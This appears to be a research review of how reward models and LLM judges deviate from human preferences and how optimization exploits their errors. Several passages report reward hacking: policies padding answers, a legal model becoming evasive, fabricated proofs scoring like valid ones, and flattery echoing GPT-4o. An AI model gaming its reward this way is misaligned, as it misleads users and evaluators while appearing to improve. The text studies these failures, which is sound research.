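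These are worst cases, and the exponential loss depends on developers comparing answers very different from those the starting policy gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match, which is closer to what happens when developers collect comparisons of the policy's own answers. Nash learning would also favor A in the essay-tips example, because A wins 53% of the comparisons. Its guarantee for the whole population doesn't protect each group within it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports experiments with people's ratings of four coffees, in which distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28 under Nash learning, compared with 1.08 for a policy that could serve groups differently.

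### Do real reward models fail where people disagree?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for the problem in existing reward models. They built Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests people had sent to a chatbot, and gathered 31,250 human judgments on answers to 50 of them. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people judged each of 10 pairs of answers. The researchers compared the average judgments with scores from six leading reward models, four LLM judges and 56 language models. Each language model's score for an answer was based on the probability it assigned to that answer.

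All three kinds of scorer tracked human ratings less closely on answers that people rated about equally good and on answers whose quality people disagreed about most. Jiang and colleagues conclude that current models rely on a single, shared idea of quality and fail to capture legitimate differences in taste.

There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the drop. A correlation depends on how much the answers differ as well as on how good the scorer is. If r is the correlation over the full range and k is the fraction of the original spread that remains, the usual formula for the restricted correlation is

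r′ = r·k / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

With r = 0.5 and half the spread, r′ is 0.28. The scorer makes the same errors as before, but the real differences it has to detect are smaller.

Choosing answers of similar quality restricts the range of average ratings by design. Choosing answers that people disagree about also restricts it, because ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 must average 3, so the most disputed answers have averages near the middle. These averages are also noisy, with a standard error of 0.28 for 25 evenly spread ratings, and no scorer can predict that noise. With pairs, an even split likewise means an average difference near zero. Jiang and colleagues got similar results with other ways of picking the subsets, but any method that selects for similarity or disagreement has this effect.

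The size of the errors is a better test, since restricting the range does not by itself make errors larger. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports both errors and correlations for one popular reward model. Three annotators estimated how ten people would split on each of 150 pairs. On prompts with one correct answer, the model's predictions correlated at 0.80 with these estimates, and the average error was 16 percentage points. On prompts with several correct answers, the correlation was 0.57 and the average error was 26 points. The error still rose from 15 to 25 points when only the kinds of data the model had been trained on were counted, so unfamiliar data does not explain the gap.

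This suggests that reward models really are worse on questions of taste, but the evidence is thin because the sample was small and the annotators were guessing what other people would say. Padmakumar and colleagues did not find the same weakness for answers that were paraphrases of each other. The average error was 18 points for paraphrases and 24 for distinct answers.

Even if range restriction explains the whole drop in Infinity-Chat, the weak correlations matter in practice. GRPO, for instance, often compares answers that are close in quality. If the small differences in their reward scores have little to do with what people prefer, strong optimization will still push the policy toward the higher-scoring answers.

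### What the re-evaluation of Infinity-Chat undermines

*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for its claim that language models all give much the same answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged three parts of that claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026).

The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers from 25 models formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues labeled 2,150 answers from the original project by what each compared time to, they found rivers in 90.2%, weaving in only 3.3%, and many rarer images in the rest. So the answers are highly concentrated, but not in two clusters. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

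Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the baseline. Jiang and colleagues had treated an embedding similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and noted that answers to unrelated prompts score only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that express different ideas in response to the *same* prompt. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The difference still needs explaining, but it is much smaller than the original baseline made it look. Nobody has yet collected a matched set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

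The last dispute is over the remedy. Jiang and colleagues argued for changes to training because the special sampling method left most of the repetition in place. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, that method has never been shown to increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. Rewording the prompt, for example by asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, lowered the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

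Another version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the quoted passages. It describes two "visually prominent regions" in a plot, presents the unrelated prompts only as a reference for the scale, and calls training one part of a broader approach.

The re-evaluation does not test the comparison between reward models and human ratings in its main text, so the case against that result depends on the restricted range. Neither study shows that pooled rewards cause models to answer alike. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, alignment and memorization among the possible causes but do not determine which are responsible.

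### Training on different groups of raters

Experiments that vary the raters give more direct evidence about training. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. Raters differed in about 85% of cases, though a difference can be as small as one point on the five-point scale.

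Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did. These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven small and medium-sized models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings gave answers about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white raters' ratings scored about 5 points higher than those trained on Black raters'. The choice of raters had a consistent but small effect. Members of the same group also disagreed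 with each other. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so one score per group would still hide much of the disagreement.

The treatment of conflicting ratings made a bigger difference:

| What the model trained on | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
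| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that developers should preserve it. The amount of data explains some of the benefit of doing so. Requiring full agreement would leave only about 260 of the 1,761 answers, so the poor result in the last row may just reflect a small dataset. Comparing averages with majority votes is fairer because both give at most one rating per answer. Averaging lets a strong objection affect the rating. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 5 have an average of 3, but the majority rating is 2.

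Averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, although it reduces all the raters' scores to a single number. This weakens the case for preserving disagreement as such. The experiment measured toxicity as judged by one language model, GPT-4o-mini, so it does not show whether any group of raters was happier with the result.

### When disagreement is noise

Some disagreement should be averaged out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitted scores rank answers by average utility if the hidden context only adds random noise to each answer's value, drawn independently from the same distribution. Lapses of attention might act like such noise. In the population where everyone values A 0.125 more than B, the 47% of labels that favor B are all slips. A single label is barely more reliable than a coin flip, but the majority of 700 labels would favor A about 95% of the time. Treating the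 slips as a minority view would train the policy to preserve mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues find that many raters answer without a settled opinion, which suggests that such noise is common.

Limiting the influence of strong preferences can also be a safeguard. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If the target were average utility, a small group that cared intensely about seeing its rivals insulted could outweigh everyone else, and anyone could gain influence by exaggerating. Pooled choices largely prevent this because they mostly leave out how strongly people feel, which is also why they underrepresent the students who need the grant.

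Averaging raters' judgments removes errors only when they point in different directions. If most raters don't know that ibuprofen can strain the kidneys of people on some blood pressure drugs, they will tend to pick the reassuring answer, and adding raters like them will make the reward model more confident in it. The minority is right in that case, and a pharmacist could confirm this. In the grant example, both groups are right about what they need, and no further evidence would make one ranking correct for everyone. A chatbot that asked about the student's finances, or a personalized reward, could serve both groups.

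## What does the learned scorer add that no rater asked for?

A reward model trained on 77,000 comparisons receives at most 77,000 bits of information about what people prefer, yet it may have billions of weights. Many settings of those weights fit the recorded choices about equally well but give different scores to answers unlike the ones raters saw. The labels aren't enough to determine which setting is right, so the outcome depends on the starting language model and on which patterns in the data were easiest to learn. An LLM judge may have no labels for the task at all, so its existing tendencies can affect its scores even more.

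### Values from the base model

Earlier work had two reward models score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Both came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favored versions of "Freedom". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this difference in ten leading open reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama.

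The question had 54 versions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The answers were nouns from a dictionary in which psychologists had marked words for *agency* (individual goals, such as success or freedom) and *communion* (relationships, such as love or family). When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

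The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.40 to 0.43, so the two groups' averages differ by about four-tenths of a standard deviation. If the ranks follow a bell curve, a random result from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

The researchers also searched all the tokens that the models' vocabularies share. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, they included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Llama-based models therefore lean toward agency only relative to Gemma-based models, since their top tokens still include more communion words than agency words.

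The results for a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less clear. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. Because the difference appeared in both cases, it looks more like a bias toward certain words than a value.

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assign to the nouns before any reward training, even in the versions without chat training. This makes size a less likely explanation for the split among the reward models, although three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion weights and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

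They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. The formula behind direct preference optimization expresses a reward as the log ratio between a trained policy and its starting policy, so one can ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The plain log ratio gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average probability:

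score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. A token that goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9 but a score near zero. One that goes from 10% to 40% has a log ratio of 1.4 and a score of 0.35. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

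To see whether preference data removes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the two small models, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference was largest at the start and shrank only during the first third of training. Across datasets of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000, and the source of the data mattered little.

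A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned toward communion more strongly than Gemma's, and it still differed from the other two even after training on 100,000 comparisons. Two outside reward models, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. Their developers trained them with a method that preserves the base model's ability to write text. That method may also preserve the base model's leanings, but no controlled experiment has tested this.

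These results are convincing evidence that the base model leaves a trace in the reward model, but weaker evidence of how much that trace matters in an ordinary conversation. The main tests used one-word answers, although earlier work found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens. The training experiments covered three model families and two kinds of value, and followed the gap on a single question. They adjusted only a small set of added weights, so training the whole network might erase more of the trace. The researchers did not train a policy against any of these reward models.

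If the policy and the reward model share a base model, that model's leanings can enter the result twice, once through the starting policy π₀, which the KL penalty keeps the policy close to, and once through the reward r. Neither a leaning toward "love" nor one toward "freedom" is a mistake, but the developer, not the raters, chose between them by picking a base model, probably without knowing it.

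### Patterns that happen to fit the labels

Some additions come from the labels. Suppose that in every labeled pair about medicines, the careful answer is also 50 words longer, and 73% of raters choose it. A reward model that gives one point for care and one that gives one point for every 50 words fit these labels equally well, so they have the same training loss. If a policy then writes a short, careful answer and a careless one that is 100 words longer, the first model scores the careful answer one point higher, while the second scores the careless answer two points higher.

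In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for such shortcuts, including four near the top of a public ranking. To test for length bias, they padded correct answers to grade-school math problems from about 170 words to about 480. Padding should not change how often a correct answer beats a wrong one. In the oldest model, it made the correct answer win much more often. In several newer models, padding hurt the correct answer, and a short wrong answer sometimes scored above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

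All five models also penalized expressions of doubt. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the models' accuracy at picking them fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the confident one higher. Yet many people in the PRISM survey wanted an AI that admits when it doesn't know.

Another test added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions on which each of the five reward models otherwise ranked the right answer first. The models then favored the user's suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Three of them shared a training pipeline but had different base models, and their rates were 24%, 31% and 43%, so the labels alone do not determine this bias either. Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depend slightly on whether a text resembles the writing of a particular language model. The correlations averaged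 about 0.1, though for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction.

Tests like these only find biases that somebody thought to look for. OpenAI found an unexpected one because users complained. It had trained ChatGPT to adopt a "Nerdy" personality on request, using a reward for playful language. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this reward favored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets in its audit. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as other responses. The personality's instructions explain part of that, since they asked for playfulness, but they did not ask for goblins.

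### Reading a reward model through a rubric

A more systematic approach is to have a language model describe what a reward model rewards. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, present OpenAI's method for this, called ARGO. It looks for a *rubric*, a set of written grading criteria, that makes an LLM judge agree with the reward model as closely as possible. It needs only the reward model's scores, and works in a loop:

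1. A language model writes many candidate rubrics.
2. A fixed LLM judge applies each rubric to pairs of answers, and the algorithm compares its preferences with the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the rubrics with the closest match more likely.
4. The next prompt includes feedback on what worked and what did not.

The mismatch is the KL divergence between the two sets of preference probabilities. When the reward model gives answer A an 80% chance of winning, the mismatch is 0.09 if the judge gives it 60% and 0.83 if the judge gives it 20%. A rubric therefore scores worst when the judge using it strongly favors the answer the reward model rates lower.

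Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to reward models trained on ratings from two populations. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B was made up of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | Concrete deliverables, "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies"; a confident tone; accepting the user's premise | The exact answer requested, with few extras; accuracy; short refusals |
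| Penalized | Too much caution; refusing to guess; abstract explanations | Invented details; false claims of having done something, such as sending an email; long menus of options |

Training a policy on Population A's reward model would encourage it to give the person with high blood pressure a definite answer without questioning their assumptions. Sodhi and colleagues warn that optimizing for such signals could amplify flattery, as happened with GPT-4o in 2025. However, the two populations also saw different prompts and answers, so the contrast does not reflect only the raters' tastes.

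They also examined a reward model for web pages. Its rubric put content, layout and typography ahead of usability and reliability, and in one example the model scored a page with broken buttons above a plainer one. The model may have accurately reflected its raters' judgments, since they had compared the pages' aesthetics. The problem arises when a developer uses a score for looks as a measure of the whole page's quality.

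As that example shows, ARGO describes the reward model but cannot reveal whether a preference came from the raters, an accident in the data or the base model. The rubric is also only a partial description. Even the better rubrics for Population A failed to match the labels on about a quarter of the pairs, and a criterion can remain in a good rubric without affecting the match. Sodhi and colleagues have not yet tested whether editing a rubric and training on the edited version changes a policy as intended.

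*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses counterfactual examples to check and filter its explanations. It found a preference for redundant elaboration, prestigious wording and uncertainty expressed in numbers in an open reward model based on Mistral. In Fein's tests, a hedge in plain words lowered the score. Scores may therefore depend on how an answer expresses doubt as well as whether it does, though the two projects studied different reward models.

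### The habits of LLM judges

Developers who use an LLM judge can write the rubric themselves, but the judge still has to apply it. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human raters on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges picked the longer answer 64.9% of the time, and the humans 60.2%. Longer answers are often better, so the human rate is a fairer baseline than 50%, and the judges exceeded it by about five points. Asking the judges for reasons did not reliably bring their verdicts closer to the raters'. They could give reasons that fitted their verdict even when it contradicted the human one.

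The size and direction of the length effect depend on the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers with the same content, where one answer was either padded to nearly three times the length or formatted with markdown (simple markup for headings and bullet points). Each score below is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other, so an unbiased judge would score zero.

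| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Formatting might make an answer easier to read, so Soumik had two people compare 30 of the formatted pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but readability alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

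Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report almost no length bias in 21 judges, including models released in early 2026. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most 0.010. That is surprisingly low, because the measure would also count any justified preference for longer answers, and Mikhailov's human raters clearly preferred them. Norman and colleagues used one rubric and one dataset for this test and caution against generalizing from it.

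Judges also respond to the order of the answers. Mikhailov and colleagues found that only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the two answers were swapped. Some of their twelve judges were small models that often failed to give a usable verdict, so stronger ones probably do better. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a point of choosing each position equally often, GPT-5.4 was 8 points off, and the small Qwen 3 8B was 19 points off. Soumik found a bias of at most 0.04, but used pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie.

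The order of the answers seems to matter most when a judge can't tell which is better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on questions with known correct verdicts. A judge's original verdict was right 60% to 69% of the time if it stayed the same when the answers were swapped, but only 47% to 51% of the time, about chance, if it changed. The judge still returns a definite verdict in these near-chance cases, and a training algorithm that receives only one order treats it like any other.

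The evidence for *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers, is more disputed. Judges often vote for their own wrong answers, but this may be because a judge that can't solve a problem also struggles to grade other models' answers to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across 37,448 evaluations, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline.

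The remainder was larger in some of the bigger models. On a general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% chance of being the better answer, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, though this figure comes from only 50 questions. Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with human raters and with unrelated judges, and found an excess of 5.2 to 11.0 points in nine of twelve pairings between a judge and a related model. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its own answers 0.41 points above the judges' average and every other model's answers below it.

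So self-preference exists, but much of what researchers had measured as self-preference was ordinary misgrading. The distinction matters less when training a policy than when ranking models on a leaderboard, because the policy learns to give wrong answers that the judge grades highly, whatever the reason for the grade.

### Is a smoother signal a truer one?

A learned scorer can also remove errors, because raters' random mistakes tend to cancel out when it pools many labels. ARGO provides some evidence of this. For Population A, rubrics fitted to the reward model's preferences reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted to the raters' original choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in the choices, giving the rubrics a cleaner signal to capture.

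They do not specify which held-out labels they used for the two figures. If they scored both sets of rubrics against the reward model's labels, the first set had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same source. If they scored each set against its own kind of label, the 64% is lower partly because no rubric can predict the raters' slips. Smoothing can be shown to have led to a better description of the raters only if both sets are tested on the raters' choices. The reward model's labels were also probabilities, so the algorithm could learn from them which pairs were close, which it could not learn from a single choice.

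Even the most favorable reading is about agreement with raters, and pooling their labels does not remove a mistake that most of them share. Suppose that on questions like the one about ibuprofen, 65% of labels favor the better answer and the rest are slips. The reward model learns to score the majority's choice higher every time, and a rubric describes the majority's preference. The same happens if 65% of labels favor the worse answer because of a shared mistake.

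| | Scattered slips | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' labels that favor the better answer | 65% | 35% |
| Reward model's labels that favor the better answer | 100% | 0% |
| Rubric's agreement with the raters' labels | 65% | 65% |
| Rubric's agreement with the reward model's labels | 100% | 100% |

The rubric's agreement rises from 65% to 100% in both cases, so we can't tell which has happened from a rise like the one Sodhi and colleagues report. Consistency doesn't show that an LLM judge is unbiased either. In Norman's tests, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias but was also the most repeatable judge, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 when it judged the same pairs again.

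*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a reward model's scores contradicted the raters' choices. The model was a small open one, trained partly on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset of 160,800 pairs. In 26% of those pairs, the trained model scored the rater's rejected answer above the chosen one. The paper's abstract links this figure to pairs on which a language model's preferences also differed from the raters', but the calculation covers all pairs.

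The 26% measures how often the reward model contradicts recorded choices, and a good reward model should contradict some of them. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. At that rate, a model that sided with the majority on every pair would contradict at least 16% of individual labels. The Anthropic dataset also mixes two sets of instructions, and when Revel and colleagues read pairs from it, they often could not tell the two answers apart.

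Other results suggest that the reward model had picked up some unwanted sensitivities. An earlier version, which had not trained on this dataset, contradicted 43% of the labels, so training helped overall. But on 8% of all pairs, the earlier version agreed with the label and the trained one did not. When another language model rewrote a sample of the answers in a different tone while keeping their meaning, agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. A more positive tone in the rejected answer raised the odds of a new disagreement by about 12%. But the preference for eloquent answers fell with training, from 1.40 points to 0.81, so human labels can also reduce what a scorer adds.

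Revel and colleagues then used GPT-4 Turbo to judge which answers were helpful and harmless. It rated both answers the same in 73% of pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training, but on only 34% of those where the reward model had disagreed with them both times. Some of the raters' labels may have been careless. But the two models may also have learned the same ideas about helpfulness from similar pretraining text, in which case their agreement is no evidence that the raters were wrong. A third language model could not settle this, because it might have learned the same ideas. People with the relevant expertise, such as pharmacists for the medical questions, could settle it by judging the disputed pairs without seeing the earlier verdicts.

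## What happens when a model is optimized hard against the surrogate?

Developers usually test a reward model on answers like the ones raters compared, where it agrees with raters about as often as they agree with each other. Developers then train a policy to give the answers that the reward model scores highest, which are also the ones it is most likely to have overrated. A reward model can therefore be right about most answers but wrong about the ones the policy gives after training.

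This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Overoptimization* happens when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Not every flawed reward model leads to overoptimization, and the kind of error matters more than the amount.

### When half of each gain is real

In the simplest case, the proxy reward U is the true reward V plus an error X, where V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. The average true reward of answers with a proxy reward of u is then

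E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If quality and error have equal variance, on average half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. An answer that scores 4 has an average true quality of 2, because high scores come partly from quality and partly from errors in the answer's favor. This proxy would still do fairly well on the usual test, putting 75% of random pairs in the right order.

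*Best-of-n sampling* shows what selection does. The policy writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With both variances equal to 1, the averages are:

| Answers to choose from | Proxy reward of the pick | True reward of the pick | True reward of the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

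The gap between the proxy and the true reward grows from 1.09 to 2.72, but the true reward never falls. Errors of this kind inflate the proxy and waste some of the search, but optimizing harder still produces better answers.

An error that is the same for every answer does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n picks the same answers. The paper also cites an analysis in which the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the errors.

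A single bug in a reward model can make the true reward fall and then recover while the proxy reward keeps rising. Suppose a reward model is exactly right, except that one answer in 1,000, good or bad, contains a phrase that adds 10 points to its score. If we pick the highest-scoring of 100 answers, its true reward averages 2.27, because the phrase seldom appears. With 3,000 answers, the average is only 0.89, because the pick is usually one of about three answers that contain the phrase. With 10,000, the average is 1.50, because about ten answers contain the phrase and the reward model still scores the better ones higher.

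### Errors with heavy tails

The recovery depends on the bug being worth a fixed 10 points. If some errors are far larger than others, selection keeps finding larger errors and never returns to favoring quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this happens. It calls a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it.

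If the proxy reward's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then demanding an ever higher proxy reward provably brings the average true reward back to where it started. If the error's tail is light enough and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward provably grows without bound instead.

The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, can fail when the surrogate's errors have heavy tails. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, a policy could leave the model's behavior unchanged 99% of the time and, in the remaining 1%, give answers with errors above 1,000, which originally had a probability of one in a billion. Those errors average 1,500, so the average proxy reward rises by about 15, while the KL divergence is only 0.15. A policy that gives answers with errors above a million, once in 100,000 times, gets the same gain with a KL divergence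 of 0.0003. Under either policy, users would almost always see the old model's behavior, with no improvement. If the errors were normally distributed, the first policy would have a KL divergence of about 5,000.

Kwa and colleagues then examined the tails of the scores from two real reward models, one small and one medium-sized. The medium-sized model, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have meant a KL divergence of 13.35, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

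So the catastrophic version of the problem was probably not a risk for those two models. Kwa and colleagues caution that light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove light-tailed errors, and that real errors are probably not independent of quality. They also note that a bounded reward rules the problem out. An LLM judge's probability of "Yes" is bounded, but the difference between its logits is not.

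### Answers unlike the ones raters saw

So far the reward model's errors have stayed the same while the policy changed. In practice the policy also moves toward kinds of answers that raters never compared, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

Suppose an answer's quality depends only on its length L in words and equals −((L − 300)/100)², so 300 words is ideal. Raters compare answers of 100 to 200 words, and quality rises by 3 points across that range. A linear reward model gives 3 points for every 100 words and orders every labeled pair correctly. But it scores a 600-word answer 15 points higher than a 100-word answer, when the true quality is 5 points lower.

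More labels would not help as long as the labeled answers have 100 to 200 words, because the line already fits them as well as a line can. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove a general version of this in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If no reward model weights reproduce human preferences exactly, the weights that best fit the starting policy's answers usually differ from those that best fit a later policy's answers. Training can then miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and training time. Fresh labels on the current policy's answers would correct the fit, but would require more human labeling.

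Length is also a problem in real training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an earlier Nvidia report, compares reward models of different sizes. A policy trained against a 7-billion-weight reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-weight reward model, and the policy's accuracy on a mathematics competition ended up about 3% higher.

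A policy can also become evasive. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained on a proxy that counted surface features of legal writing. The model produced more citations and jargon but stopped committing to an answer. The paper proves that if such a proxy has no penalty for abstaining, the noncommittal policy is optimal. The experiment was small (84 test questions), and its proxy was unusually easy to exploit.

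*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking to compression. Many different behaviors receive the same score, so a valid proof may earn no more than a fabricated one, and optimization then favors whichever is easier to produce. This account fits many known failures, but it does not predict how much a model can be optimized against a given reward model before they appear.

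### The first measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this carefully. Human labels were too expensive, so the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project stood in for the human raters. It labeled the data used to train smaller proxy reward models, and its scores counted as the true reward.

As optimization increased, the true reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were

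best-of-n: d(α − βd)  reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α sets the early gains and β the later losses. The best-of-n formula, chosen from results with up to 1,000 answers, also predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping earlier, and did not give a better true reward at the same distance from the starting policy.

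Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy cannot make the true reward fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the proxy's training data. They found that more labels helped, but could not find a simple formula for how much.

### How labels and effort limit the gain

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a formula. In their model, every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer suitable with probability p. Developers have M comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt, and the trained policy may move at most K from the starting policy in KL divergence. The average true reward can then rise by at most

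σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Whichever of the two quantities is smaller, effort or data, sets the ceiling. The proof treats them separately.

The starting policy knows nothing about rewards, so its answers are random draws from the normal distribution. A standard inequality limits how far the average of any quantity can move when a distribution changes by a KL divergence of K. For normal rewards it gives, for every t > 0,

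gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data limit comes from counting the answers that were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one brings no gain on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the best of n normal draws is on average at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average answer instead.

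The ceiling holds for noisy labels as well as perfect ones, and for any way of using the comparisons, with or without a reward model. With p = 0.001, it works out as follows:

| Comparisons | Ceiling in standard deviations | KL beyond which more effort cannot raise it |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 3 million | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| 30 million | 4.7 | 11.0 |

Collecting ten times as many labels raises the ceiling from 3.6 to 4.2. Doubling the ceiling from 3.6 to 7.2 would take about 65 trillion comparisons. The right amount of optimization also depends on the data. In best-of-n sampling, a KL of 6.4 corresponds to choosing from about 1,600 answers and a KL of 8.7 to choosing from about 16,000, so a developer with 300,000 labels has little reason to search through more than a couple of thousand answers.

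The formula describes a plateau and does not by itself predict a decline. It also does not guarantee that a policy can get close to the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues show that M comparisons can bring a policy within a constant factor of the ceiling if they are used to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals the full ranking of those answers. This result requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, so at p = 0.001 it takes at least 8 million comparisons.

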